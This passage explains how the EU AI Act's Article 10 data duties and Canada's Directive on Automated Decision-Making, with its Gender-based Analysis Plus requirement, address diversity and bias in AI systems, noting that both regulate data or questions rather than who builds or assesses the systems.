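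The Act's firm requirements concern data. Under Article 10, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide on loans or welfare benefits, must use data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The first duty applies the representative concept of diversity, with those people as the reference population. Because both duties concern the data rather than the developers, a team whose members all have the same background could fulfil them.

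Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions in the federal government. Since a 2023 amendment, it has required departments to carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus for systems above the lowest of four impact levels. The "plus" stands for factors such as ethnicity, age and disability. The analysis must cover how the system, its data and its decisions affect people who differ in gender or these other factors, and what the department has done or plans to do about the risks.

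This duty is binding, but it is internal government policy and doesn't apply to private companies that use AI for their own purposes. It also regulates which questions a department asks but not who asks them, so an official who has never applied for a benefit can complete the analysis. The quality of the answers will depend on whether that official talks to people who have applied.
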